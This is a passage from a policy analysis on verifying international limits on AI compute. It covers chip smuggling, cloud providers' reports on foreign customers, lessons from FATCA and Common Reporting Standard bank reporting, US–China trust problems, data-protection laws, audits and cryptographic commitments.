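Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which is more than half of ChinaTalk's figure for remote access. A provider report cannot cover these chips. At most, it can draw attention to them indirectly, if a provider that bought 20,000 chips can account for the use of only 12,000.

Companies and governments have repeatedly tried physical audits. Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to The Information, cited by Fortune (2025). Nvidia also checked on Megaspeed's chips, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and located the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited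 eight data centre operators, but two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Stanciuc also relays Bloomberg's finding that the count Nvidia had given US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners was 50,000 too low.

This shows that auditors need a complete list of purchases before they start counting, though it doesn't prove that the chips were smuggled. Auditors also need to be independent of the seller and able to return without warning. Labour would be a minor expense. At the $102.30 an hour that BIS used in 2024, two officials could each spend 40 hours at a site for about $8,200 plus travel. Getting permission is harder. According to Singapore, even the US check on Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary. Malaysia's ministry has warned that its visits to Speedmatrix's data centres should not be taken as clearance.

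Singapore's police also had trouble getting records. They could not rely on the companies' declarations alone, so they asked for records from the countries the servers came from and went to. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro provided limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US agencies brought limited help. An agreement would have to oblige states and suppliers to share such records, or a verifier could have the same trouble getting them.

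Chip location verification would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply is inconclusive, because a network delay could also cause it. The method requires secure keys in the chips, a network of trusted servers and operators who accept regular contact with an outside authority. None of the published checks on Megaspeed seems to have used it. The method would also detect only chips that had moved, since a GB300 in Johor would produce the same result whoever was renting it.

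### Access to a finished model

Instead of renting chips, a foreign company can pay a developer to run a finished model and send back the answers. The compute provider's customer is then the developer. The 2024 US proposal covered raw computing infrastructure, so it would not have required an identity check on a customer who bought only answers.

The compute involved is usually modest. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it processes. A customer who bought 10 trillion tokens from a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would account for 2 × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a sixth of the compute used for the training run in the Malaysian example. But the customer also benefits from all the compute used to train the model, and may use the model's answers to train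 another one.

Whether this is a gap depends on the agreement. If the agreement limits training, the developer's state should declare the training run, and records of the customer would add nothing. If it limits a state's total use of AI, developers would have to report their large foreign customers too. Developers bill by the token, so they could easily supply the totals, but they have many more customers than a provider that rents out whole clusters, so reporting would harm privacy more.

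### When provider and customer state both want secrecy

Most of these remedies depend on at least one party reporting truthfully. A rental is hardest to catch when both the provider and the customer state want to hide it. Suppose the provider in Malaysia leaves the Chinese firm's 4,000 chips out of its report and China leaves them out of its declaration. The two figures would match, and better ownership checks wouldn't help because the provider already knows who the customer is.

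Malaysia's inventory is then the best remaining evidence. It lists 10,000 chips, and the provider has to explain what all of them are doing. If the provider claims that 4,000 are idle, the verifier can check the electricity meter, since 4,000 busy H100s would draw about 5 megawatts and idle ones much less. If the provider instead claims to be using them for its own work, the verifier would have to ask for evidence, such as job logs or a trained model, which the provider might refuse to share to protect its trade secrets.

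An outside auditor could also compare the provider's reports with its bank statements and tax accounts. A provider hiding a six-month rental of 4,000 H100s would need to disguise about $35 million in income, at $2 per chip-hour. These audits would be expensive for small providers, and an auditor whom the provider chooses and pays may not look very hard.

Employees are another possible source. Reuters saw Megaspeed's contract approvals though no rule required the company to publish them. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would make such disclosures more likely, but a verifier couldn't rely on them.

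These checks become much weaker if the host state helps hide the rental. It could leave the 4,000 chips out of its inventory and keep inspectors away from the building, so that no record would include them. If the provider also belonged to the customer state, there might be no payment to an outside company. The verifier would have to find the chips by other means, and would probably still need a source inside one of the organisations to learn who was using them.

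## How well has bank reporting on foreign customers worked?

Banks have sent governments routine reports on their foreign customers since 2015. The customer's home country receives the report and compares it with the customer's tax return, so bank reporting is the closest precedent for provider reports. One important difference is that taxpayers make the declarations and a government checks them, whereas under a compute agreement governments would make the declarations. Foreign debt is a better comparison on that point.

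### Why a third party's report matters

In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's wages and interest to the tax authority, while the self-employed largely report their own income. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, studied how much difference this makes, using a sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

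People evaded tax on 0.23% of the positive income that a third party had reported, and on less than 1% in every category. The rate for self-employment income was around 40%. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because people already declared almost all of it.

Reporting by Danish banks works partly because the authority that receives the reports can also audit and fine the banks. Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, as Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*. Singapore could, but it has no tax revenue of its own at stake.

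### From the account to the tax return

Before automatic reporting, a tax authority usually had to ask a foreign government about a particular person and give grounds for suspicion. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 countries pressed tax havens to sign treaties that allowed such requests. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, found that the treaties moved deposits to the least compliant havens. The 2024 US proposal for cloud providers had a similar weakness, since most customer files would have stayed with the provider until an investigator asked for them.

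In March 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which made reporting routine by requiring foreign banks to identify their American account holders and report on them to the US tax authority, the IRS. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends on American securities. Few large banks can do without these payments, so nearly all of them agreed to report. Many report through their own governments, which have signed bilateral agreements with the United States. The first reports arrived in 2015. The BIS rule of November 2026 uses similar leverage by putting a data centre's supply of new chips at risk.

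The G20 endorsed a multilateral version in 2013. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked out the details in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) the following year, and the first exchanges took place in 2017. Suppose a Danish resident keeps money in Singapore through a company in the British Virgin Islands:

1. The bank in Singapore establishes where the account holder is resident for tax. Since the holder is a company, it must say whether it is active (it mainly does business) or passive (it mainly collects interest, dividends or rent). The bank checks the answer against what it knows.
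2. If the company is passive, the bank identifies the people who control it, and so finds the Dane. If the company is active, the bank doesn't have to look for them.
3. Once a year, the bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to Singapore's tax authority.
4. Singapore forwards the report to Denmark, and sends another to the company's own jurisdiction if the two exchange information.
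5. The Danish authority tries to match the report to a taxpayer by tax number, name, date of birth and address.
6. It compares the report with the tax return, and can write to the taxpayer or start an audit.

The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) counts 116 participating jurisdictions. In 2024 they exchanged information on over 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard*, 97% of jurisdictions have kept their commitment to exchange information, but that is weak evidence of the reports' quality. An earlier OECD review, cited by Boas and colleagues, found 36% of 101 jurisdictions non-compliant or only partially compliant.

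### What happened to offshore deposits

Tax authorities rarely let researchers see the reports, so most early studies looked at deposits instead. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, compared cross-border deposits in tax havens with those elsewhere between late 2014 and autumn 2017. They found that the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) reduced deposits in havens by 11.9%, or 11.5% in the version summarised in the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax Evasion and Inequality*. The Observatory also summarises a study that put the average effect of automatic exchange at 25%, with a stronger effect for the CRS than for FATCA. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, give a range of 12% to 35% across the literature.

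These figures can't show how much more tax people paid. Somebody who closed an account in Jersey may have brought the money home and declared it, but may also have bought a flat in London or moved the money to a country outside the scheme.

### Matching the reports in Denmark

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Boas and colleagues had every report that foreign banks sent to the tax authority from 2016 to 2019, about 650,000 a year. They matched these with Danes' incomes, wealth and international bank transfers. To measure how much money returned to Denmark, they compared transfers from Danes' own accounts in tax havens with payments such as wages and fees from other people's accounts there, which the reporting reform should not have affected. The two moved in parallel until 2012. After the reform was announced in 2013, transfers from Danes' own accounts rose by 150% relative to the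 other payments, almost entirely because of the richest 1%.

Boas and colleagues estimate that, of every 100 kroner Danes would have hidden abroad without the reform, owners brought about 40 back to Denmark and began to declare another 20. A further 10 remained undeclared, but an audit could now find them. The last 30 stayed hidden. Boas and colleagues therefore estimate that the offshore tax gap fell by about 70%, although that includes the 10 kroner on which tax has yet to be collected. This total is less certain than the changes in behaviour because it depends on how much people would have hidden without the reform.

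The tax authority then audited 543 people who had declared at least 5,000 kroner (about $800) less foreign income than their banks had reported. Around 80% of those with small or medium gaps had underreported, but only about 45% of those with the 100 largest gaps had. Very large gaps often came from errors. Some banks had reported the wrong amount or currency, or income for people who had none or didn't live in Denmark, and some taxpayers had put the income in the wrong box. Someone comparing compute records should probably check for similar errors before treating the largest gaps as the most suspicious.

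Overall, Danes failed to declare at least 16% of the interest and dividends that foreign banks reported in 2019. By comparison, they failed to declare 40% of self-employment income and under 1% of income that third parties within Denmark reported.

Some banks sent no report at all. To estimate how many, Boas and colleagues looked at 20,383 people who had made transfers to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020, and who must therefore have had an account at the end of 2019. The Danish authority could match only 48% of them to a bank report. Part of the shortfall was due to poor matching, since it could match only 68% of all reports on individuals to a taxpayer. If matching worked equally well for both groups, the share with no report was

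(68% − 48%) ÷ 68% ≈ 30%.

These accounts held only about 17% of the group's foreign wealth, so they seem to have been smaller than average. Banks may have left them out deliberately or by mistake, or the owners may have used a loophole.

Reporting quality also varied between banks. About a quarter of foreign banks sent only reports that nobody could match to a taxpayer, and almost all of these banks were small. Reporting was better from countries where banks already supply the figures for residents' tax returns. A country that made its cloud providers report on domestic customers might likewise get better reports on foreign ones.

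### How much evasion remains?

Norwegian data suggest that the reform also deterred new evasion. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*, studied households that transferred more than 100,000 kroner to a tax haven in a year. Before 2013, these households' tax payments fell by around 7% when they made such a transfer. From 2013, the fall was under 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wealthy people also became less likely to send money through holding companies, which suggests that they had not just switched to a more complicated way of hiding it.

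The worldwide effect is less clear. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion fell by a factor of about three in ten years, which is close to the Danish result. But Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, and countries differ in how strictly they enforce the standard. In *Lost in Information*, Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2024) built a database of national enforcement and combined it with data on transfers to Norway. According to Parrinello's summary of their work in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), strong enforcement in a haven raised repatriation by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

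*Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that bank reports cover between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth, depending on the country, among countries with the most detailed data. Oxfam's *Panama Papers 10 year anniversary Methodology note* (2026) estimates that untaxed offshore wealth equaled roughly 2–4% of world GDP from 2018 to 2022, the last year with data.

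The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) gives a much higher figure for undeclared wealth, $13.6 trillion, or 9% of world GDP. Its method resembles the three-way comparison for compute. If countries report more foreign-owned investments than the investors' home countries do, it treats the difference as undeclared wealth. Yet its figure is larger than the $11.5 trillion that EU Tax Observatory researchers estimate for all household financial wealth in offshore centres in 2022. The Danish estimate is more convincing because it follows people and accounts, but it covers only one country in the system's first few years.

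### Customers who moved or changed category

Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used leaked data from an Isle of Man bank with about 4,500 customers. The bank was responsible for reporting only 19% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. The duty to report the other 81% fell on investment advisers, trust managers and similar firms, some of which the customers may have controlled. Of the wealth the bank was responsible for, it appears to have reported half. Another 32% fell under loopholes, and the remaining 18% went unreported although Bomare and Collin thought it reportable. The bank's own reports therefore covered about a tenth of the total (0.19 × 0.5 = 9.5%). The other firms may have reported some of the rest, but the leak doesn't show how much.

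The bank reported nearly everything for customers who held accounts in their own names. A company account was easier to keep out of the reports, for instance if the company was active and based in the Isle of Man, or if it already had an account holding less than $250,000. Company owners were about 10% more likely to close their accounts after their country announced that it would join the reporting system.

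Other people changed what they owned or where they appeared to live. According to Parrinello, about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the standard doesn't cover. Some countries sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and if a customer shows the bank a new passport, the bank's report may go to the wrong government. Deposits in havens from countries with such schemes rose by about 50% after the schemes began. Dozens of countries have now agreed to exchange data on property or crypto-assets. The first exchanges are due in 2028, about 11 years after the first exchanges of bank account data.

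### The United States outside the system

The United States started automatic reporting but never joined the CRS. Under FATCA, foreign banks report the balances of American-owned accounts, which totaled roughly $4 trillion in 2018. The United States sends less information back. Denmark's FATCA reports from the US show interest and dividends but not balances, so Danish officials can't tell how much a Dane keeps in a US account that pays no income.

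This gave people who wanted secrecy an obvious place to go. Boas and colleagues cite evidence that some of the money leaving tax havens went to countries outside the standard, most notably the United States. They also suggest that Brazil and Canada receive reports on surprisingly little wealth because their residents keep more of it in the United States. The Tax Justice Network says that by 2021 the United States had become the favourite place to hide wealth abroad. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, confirm that the United States, Britain and the Asian financial centres have all gained a larger share of offshore wealth. But Britain and the main Asian centres take part in the CRS, so secrecy can't be the only reason for these gains.

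FATCA shows that a powerful country can make foreign companies report without offering equal treatment in return. Other countries may then build a broader system on the same model, and the powerful country can stay outside it for more than a decade. A compute scheme in which American providers reported on Chinese customers, and nobody reported on American ones, would have a similar gap, and China would be harder to persuade to accept it than Switzerland was to accept FATCA.

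### When a government is the one declaring

The World Bank asks governments that borrow from it to report their foreign debts loan by loan. Lenders have their own records of these loans, which can be compared with the borrowers' reports. China, now the largest official creditor, doesn't report its lending to the World Bank. In 2021 the economists Sebastian Horn, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch published their own list of Chinese loans and found that about half of the lending was missing from the World Bank's statistics.

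Some of these omissions may have been mistakes. The World Bank notes that underreporting is most pronounced in poor countries with weak governance, and that much of the hidden debt was owed by state-owned companies and special-purpose vehicles, whose reporting is uneven. A finance ministry may not know what a state railway has borrowed, just as a government might not know what its AI companies rent abroad. But governments also leave out a larger share of their loans from China as their debts approach the thresholds set by the World Bank. That looks deliberate, and a cap on compute would give governments the same reason to underreport.

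In one of the best-known cases, the Wall Street Journal, and then the International Monetary Fund (IMF), revealed in 2016 that Mozambique's government had hidden more than $1 billion of debt. The lenders, mainly Credit Suisse and the Russian bank VTB, knew about the loans, but nobody had compared their books with the government's declarations.

*Hidden Debt Revelations*, a study of 119 editions of international debt statistics covering up to 187 countries, finds that later editions raise the original debt figures by about 1% of GDP on average. Governments accumulate hidden debt in good times, and it tends to come out in bad times, often during an IMF programme or a default, when lenders want their money back and somebody has a strong reason to go through the contracts. Even then, reconciling a government's debts with its creditors' records can be slow. In 2021 it took Zambia and Chad more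 than six months each.

Creditors don't always disclose their lending either. *Hidden Defaults* (Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022) found that countries have restructured their debts to Chinese lenders more often than their debts to bondholders or to the Paris Club of creditor governments. The parties do not disclose the missed payments or the terms. When neither the borrower nor the lender discloses a loan, outsiders have to reconstruct it from other sources.

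### How far this carries over to compute

Banks and compute providers both keep good records because they handle their customers' money, and both struggle to see who owns a customer. The banking evidence is weakest on the customers who would matter most for AI. An AI developer does business, so the CRS would normally class it as active and the bank wouldn't have to look for its owners. A developer listed on a stock exchange, like Alibaba or Tencent, would be outside the CRS altogether. Most of the Danish results are about individuals, and matching works much better for individuals than for companies. Parrinello gives matching rates of 82% to 96% for accounts that individuals hold directly. In Denmark and Britain, only 60% of the passive companies could be matched to their owners.

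Boas and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the lack of an internationally valid company number. Foreign banks often don't have the number that a company uses in its home country, and a cloud provider might not either. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies use in financial markets, could serve as an international number, but most companies don't have one. An agreement could require every large customer to get one before renting compute.

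Reports on compute would be easier to review than bank reports because there would be far fewer of them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms use 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely. If providers had to name the customer only for rentals of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, those firms could account for at most about 1,030 such rentals. A small team could review that many by hand, whereas Denmark alone receives 650,000 bank reports a year. Inspectors can also count chips on site, which they can't do with bank balances.

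The Isle of Man case suggests that an agreement should not let a provider pass its reporting duty to a reseller. Even if resellers report, the firm operating the chips should also report the whole rental, since it usually has more to lose than a reseller and is easier to inspect.

A verifier would also need to catch a larger share of what is hidden than a tax authority does. Recovering 70% of lost tax is an excellent result for a finance minister, because every krona is worth the same and the rest can be pursued the next year. If provider reports missed 17% of Chinese firms' remote compute, the share of wealth that went unreported in the Danish transfer sample, they would miss about 175,000 H100-equivalents, more than the four rentals tabulated earlier combined. At 40% utilisation, those could do around 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in six months. The true share might be much lower because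 there are so few providers, but a state with something to hide would also try harder to avoid detection than an ordinary Danish taxpayer.

Military use has no real parallel in banking, since tax authorities do not ask about each other's armed forces. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies use compute, and few governments would let a provider name them in a report that a rival might read. If providers left them out, reported use would fall short of the host state's inventory, and the verifier could not tell a secret weapons project from a hidden training run. States could instead report all such use as one total without names. But a state might then include a prohibited training run in that total, much as a company holding somebody's savings can tell its bank it is an active business.

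Bank reporting also took a long time to become useful. The G20 endorsed it in 2013, and the first data arrived in 2017. Norway made only limited use of the data before 2022, mainly because they came too late, didn't clearly identify the account's owner or gave uncertain amounts. A compute scheme with a few hundred providers should be much quicker to set up. But even if it took a third of the nine years from 2013 to 2022, an agreement signed in 2027 would not produce reliable comparisons until 2030.

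## Would a rival state believe the reports?

A Chinese official reading an American company's list of its Chinese customers would have to consider whether the US government had told the company what to write. Most of the largest compute providers are American or Chinese, and each must obey its own government, which would probably be a party to the agreement. A Danish tax inspector reading a report from a bank in Singapore has to watch for mistakes and negligence, but need not worry that Singapore's government dictated the report.

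Heim and colleagues give examples of the Chinese and US governments' power over companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and companies to help the intelligence services when told to. In 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A state deciding whether to limit its own AI development based on providers' records would be unlikely to ignore these powers, although neither example shows a government making a provider falsify a record.

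Promises of neutrality may not do much to persuade a rival state. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks. Five years later it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. Heim and colleagues see this as a sign that voluntary rules have limits.

### Who gains from a false report

In the Malaysian example, a US provider rents 4,000 H100s to a Chinese firm for six months. By leaving the rental out of its report, the provider could protect about $35 million in revenue, and since November 2026 it might also avoid admitting that it had no licence. China would also benefit from the omission if it had left the chips out of its own declaration. The US government would normally want the report to be accurate, but it might withhold it to avoid embarrassing an American company or to keep watching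 the customer in secret.

Washington would be more tempted to exaggerate Chinese use, either to accuse China of cheating or to justify leaving the agreement. Inventing a customer would be risky, because the provider would need 4,000 chips in Malaysia's inventory that nobody else was visibly using. Relabelling a real customer would be easier. Suppose a Singapore firm with Chinese founders and shareholders from several countries rents the chips, and the provider reports that its ultimate parent is Chinese. The chip count would be correct, so the verifier would have to decide who controls the firm, which may be a matter of judgement.

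A Chinese provider with French or Indonesian customers would have similar commercial reasons to protect them, and Beijing would have little reason to interfere. A Chinese provider that rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer is harder to trust. Both companies answer to Beijing, and neither is likely to report a training run that Beijing wants to hide. The United States would therefore learn very little from the absence of a report.

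A duty to report "foreign" customers might not cover this rental, since the customer is not foreign to the provider. An agreement could fix this by defining a foreign customer as one from outside the host state. If Microsoft rented chips in Abu Dhabi to another American company, it would then have to report that rental too.

Providers from third states have less reason to lie for either side. Nscale, the British company that rents chips in Indonesia to Tencent, is an example. But these providers want to keep their customers, and their governments may want the investment. Heim and colleagues warn that some states might offer weak oversight to attract AI companies, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. The providers also need American chips, and their host states could face US penalties for tolerating evasion. China could therefore suspect them of slanting their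 reports to please the United States, while the United States could suspect them of shielding valuable customers. Even so, both sides would probably find these reports easier to accept than reports from each other's providers.

A report is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the provider's home government. If American providers' figures agree with China's declaration, sceptics in Washington can't easily dismiss the figures as Chinese propaganda. A report from a Chinese provider showing more Chinese use than Beijing had declared would be more convincing still. But in a dispute, the reports most likely to matter are from American companies accusing China or Chinese companies clearing it, and the other side would trust these least.

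### What each side would learn about the other

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including 1.03 million that they access remotely. If every provider outside China reported its Chinese customers, the reports could cover more than a third of these firms' compute. American developers do most of their work in the United States, often on chips that they or an American partner own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud providers' records do not cover chips that an organisation runs on its own premises. If American developers used 10 million H100-equivalents and rented 250,000 of them from foreign companies, the same reporting duty on foreign providers would reveal only 2.5% of their compute.

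The names would be more sensitive than the totals. A list of customers, sites and dates could show which Chinese developer was preparing a large training run, and roughly when it would finish. Under present US rules, the list would go to BIS, which also decides which Chinese companies to blacklist and which rentals to license. China would get no comparable list of Google's or OpenAI's clusters.

China could object that it would be giving its main rival, the United States, a detailed view of its AI industry, through companies that the US government can compel, and getting almost nothing in return. This objection seems close to decisive against a scheme run by the US government alone. China might still see some value in accurate reports. If the US government accused it of secretly renting 100,000 chips, complete records could help refute the charge, but only if the US government could not have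 edited them.

Supporters of provider reporting have three possible replies to China's objection.

**Reciprocal duties on Chinese providers.** Alibaba would report its foreign customers just as Microsoft does. This would be easy to offer but would not achieve much, because few American AI developers are likely to rent from Alibaba. The United States would learn about Alibaba's customers in Indonesia or Brazil, and China would still learn little about American use. (The tax system has the opposite problem, since the United States receives more data than it sends because its duties are lighter.)

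**Equal treatment of domestic use.** Every operator above a certain size would report all its users, including itself, wherever they are. Google would have to report its training clusters in the United States, and Alibaba its clusters in China. This would remove most of the asymmetry, and it is closer to what researchers have proposed for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that five include reporting of compute use, while only two include know-your-customer duties for providers. But the United States would have the most to disclose, and it would be setting up a register of its own AI industry for a rival to check, which is more than a modest change to its existing export rules.

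China might accept unequal reports in return for access to chips or the right to inspect American data centres. Heim and colleagues describe a "club approach", in which countries can buy advanced chips only if they adopt the oversight rules. They warn that this could harm the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chip technology. Chip licences would probably interest China more than another country's customer lists. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had excluded chip export controls from the September talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue.

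### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have objected to the US rules as barriers to trade. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department moved to close what it regarded as loopholes in its chip controls, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls under the pretext of national security (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

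The ministry responded more sharply to the remote-access rule. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson said on 17 November that the United States had "arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese and foreign companies, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The rule took effect two days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

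Both statements are about access to chips, and neither addresses whether China would accept customer reports under an agreement that left the rentals lawful. They are not a refusal, although they make it hard to imagine China welcoming reports to BIS.

After the US government ordered its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI products, China's commerce ministry condemned the order and urged the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). An academic assessment of the leaders' May meeting from China's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but it covered the relationship in general and came six months before the remote-access rule.

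### Did the 2026 talks cover data exchange?

The public accounts of the talks do not mention any exchange of data on compute or customers. In May, the United States and China set up boards to manage their economic relations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the boards as a "management device" that left out AI, advanced chips and export controls.

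The September talks came closer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was very important to move from opacity to more transparency between the two leading AI powers, though he was describing a communication channel, not a treaty. Stanciuc also relays a Nikkei report that the US side intended to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a data exchange, but the information would concern matters such as cyberattacks, not who rents chips.

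The governments then announced something vaguer, the dialogue and incident channel described earlier. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House and China's State Council, which promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" in the dialogue. Bessent's later plan to share testing methods concerned models, not compute. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026).

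### Which laws stand in the way?

Even a provider that wanted to report could run into laws on secrecy and data transfer. These are the main provisions:

| Law | What the provision does | What it means for a provider report |
|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval | Alibaba could not simply send BIS customer files from its servers in China |
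| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 48 | Recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, unless another legal ground allows the transfer | Affects the names of owners and staff, but not a company's name or number of chips |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law | Protects customers' files; its effect on the provider's own invoices is less clear |
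| US CLOUD Act (2018) | Requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad | Lets US investigators obtain particular records, but does not create a routine report |

The Chinese and European provisions would hinder unilateral American demands more than they would hinder an agreement. China could approve the transfers when it joined, and both EU provisions explicitly allow orders based on an international agreement. If China didn't regard an international secretariat as a law enforcement agency, Article 36 might not apply to it, though other Chinese rules on exporting important data still could.

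Experience between allies suggests that reporting rules would need careful drafting. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's top court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that American providers could report an allied country's customers to that country's own government, in return for some exchange of information. This might solve a privacy dispute with France, but it would weaken the check on a French declaration because the evidence would pass through the French government. A verifier would therefore need its own copy of the reports.

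The CLOUD Act mainly affects whether a rival state would trust the reports. Congress passed it after the US government had trouble getting data that American providers stored abroad. A Malaysian or Chinese official would know that a US court could order an American company to hand over customer records from a data centre in Johor. The Act also allows agreements that let foreign governments request data directly from American providers, but those agreements are for investigating serious crime, not for verifying treaties.

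Heim and colleagues argue that confidential computing could keep governments from forcing a provider to hand over sensitive data, because the provider could not read it. But the provider would still need the customer's name and chip-hours to send a bill, so a government could still demand those.

A customer may also regard its chip-hours as a trade secret, since competitors could infer from a new contract for 50,000 chips that a large model is on the way. Trade-secret law generally does not override a legal duty to inform public authorities, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, for example, leaves such duties in place. The larger worry is what the recipient does with the information. A US federal employee who unlawfully reveals a company's secrets commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, but a new secretariat would need equivalent rules for its staff. The agreement should also specify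 who compensates a company after a leak.

### An international secretariat

If providers sent their reports to an international secretariat instead of BIS, no single government would be the first, and perhaps the only, reader. The secretariat could prove what it had received and when, and that it had applied the same calculation to everyone. But it could not tell from a report alone whether the provider had told the truth.

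States would also have to decide who sees the customers' names. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort and receive the declarations, reports, inspection results and registers, so neither would have to rely on the secretariat's conclusions. But sharing provider reports this way would give each rival the customer lists that make the scheme so sensitive.

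The secretariat could instead keep the names to itself and tell states only about unexplained gaps. States would then have to trust its staff, and they would have some reason not to, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A compromise would be to let analysts from both countries read the reports in a secure room without taking copies. The analysts could still memorize the most important names, though probably not thousands of rows of chip-hour figures.

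Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Releasing customers' names could also require approval from several parties, but the state under suspicion should not have a veto. It would be better for an independent panel to decide.

### Independent audit

An auditor can compare a provider's report with its accounts and logs to see whether they are consistent. Counting a sample of chips can also establish that the hardware exists, but neither check proves that the provider's records are complete.

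Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors accredited by BIS could carry out many export-control checks, though no such accreditation system exists yet. The idea suits export control because BIS is short of staff and money, but China would see the auditors as dependent on its rival for their licence to work. An international scheme would need joint accreditation, or audits by two firms, one chosen by each side. Providers should pay for the audits through a common fund, so that they can't choose their own auditors.

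Forgery would remain a problem. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips through export documents would be enough on its own only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. In the Super Micro smuggling case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. A state's intelligence service could presumably deceive inspectors more convincingly.

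Auditors could also test providers with secret purchases. For example, a front company could rent 1,000 H100s for a week, which would cost about $336,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the rental is missing from the next report, the auditor has direct evidence that the report is incomplete. If it appears, this shows only that the provider reports customers it has no special reason to hide. A provider working with the Chinese government would know which customer to omit and would still report the front company correctly.

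### Commitments to records made in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix the contents of a record without revealing them. The provider takes a record *m*, such as "Firm X, 4,000 H100s, January", and a long random number *r*. It then publishes

c = H(m, r),

where H is a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from *c* to the record, or find a different record that gives the same *c*. If a dispute arises in June, the provider reveals *m* and *r* to the verifier, who recalculates *c* and compares it with the published string. The random number stops a rival from trying likely entries, such as "Alibaba, 4,000 H100s, January", until one matches.

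A match proves that the provider fixed the record before publishing *c* and has not changed it since. This would rule out rewriting old invoices after an accusation. It does not prove that the provider made a commitment for every rental, or that the record was true in January, because a provider can commit to a false record from the start.

Commitments would be more useful if the provider, Malaysia and China all published commitments to their half-yearly figures before any of them revealed a number. None could then adjust its figure to match the others. A provider acting alone would have to choose a false figure without knowing what China had declared. But if the provider and China had agreed on the false figure beforehand, their reports would still match.

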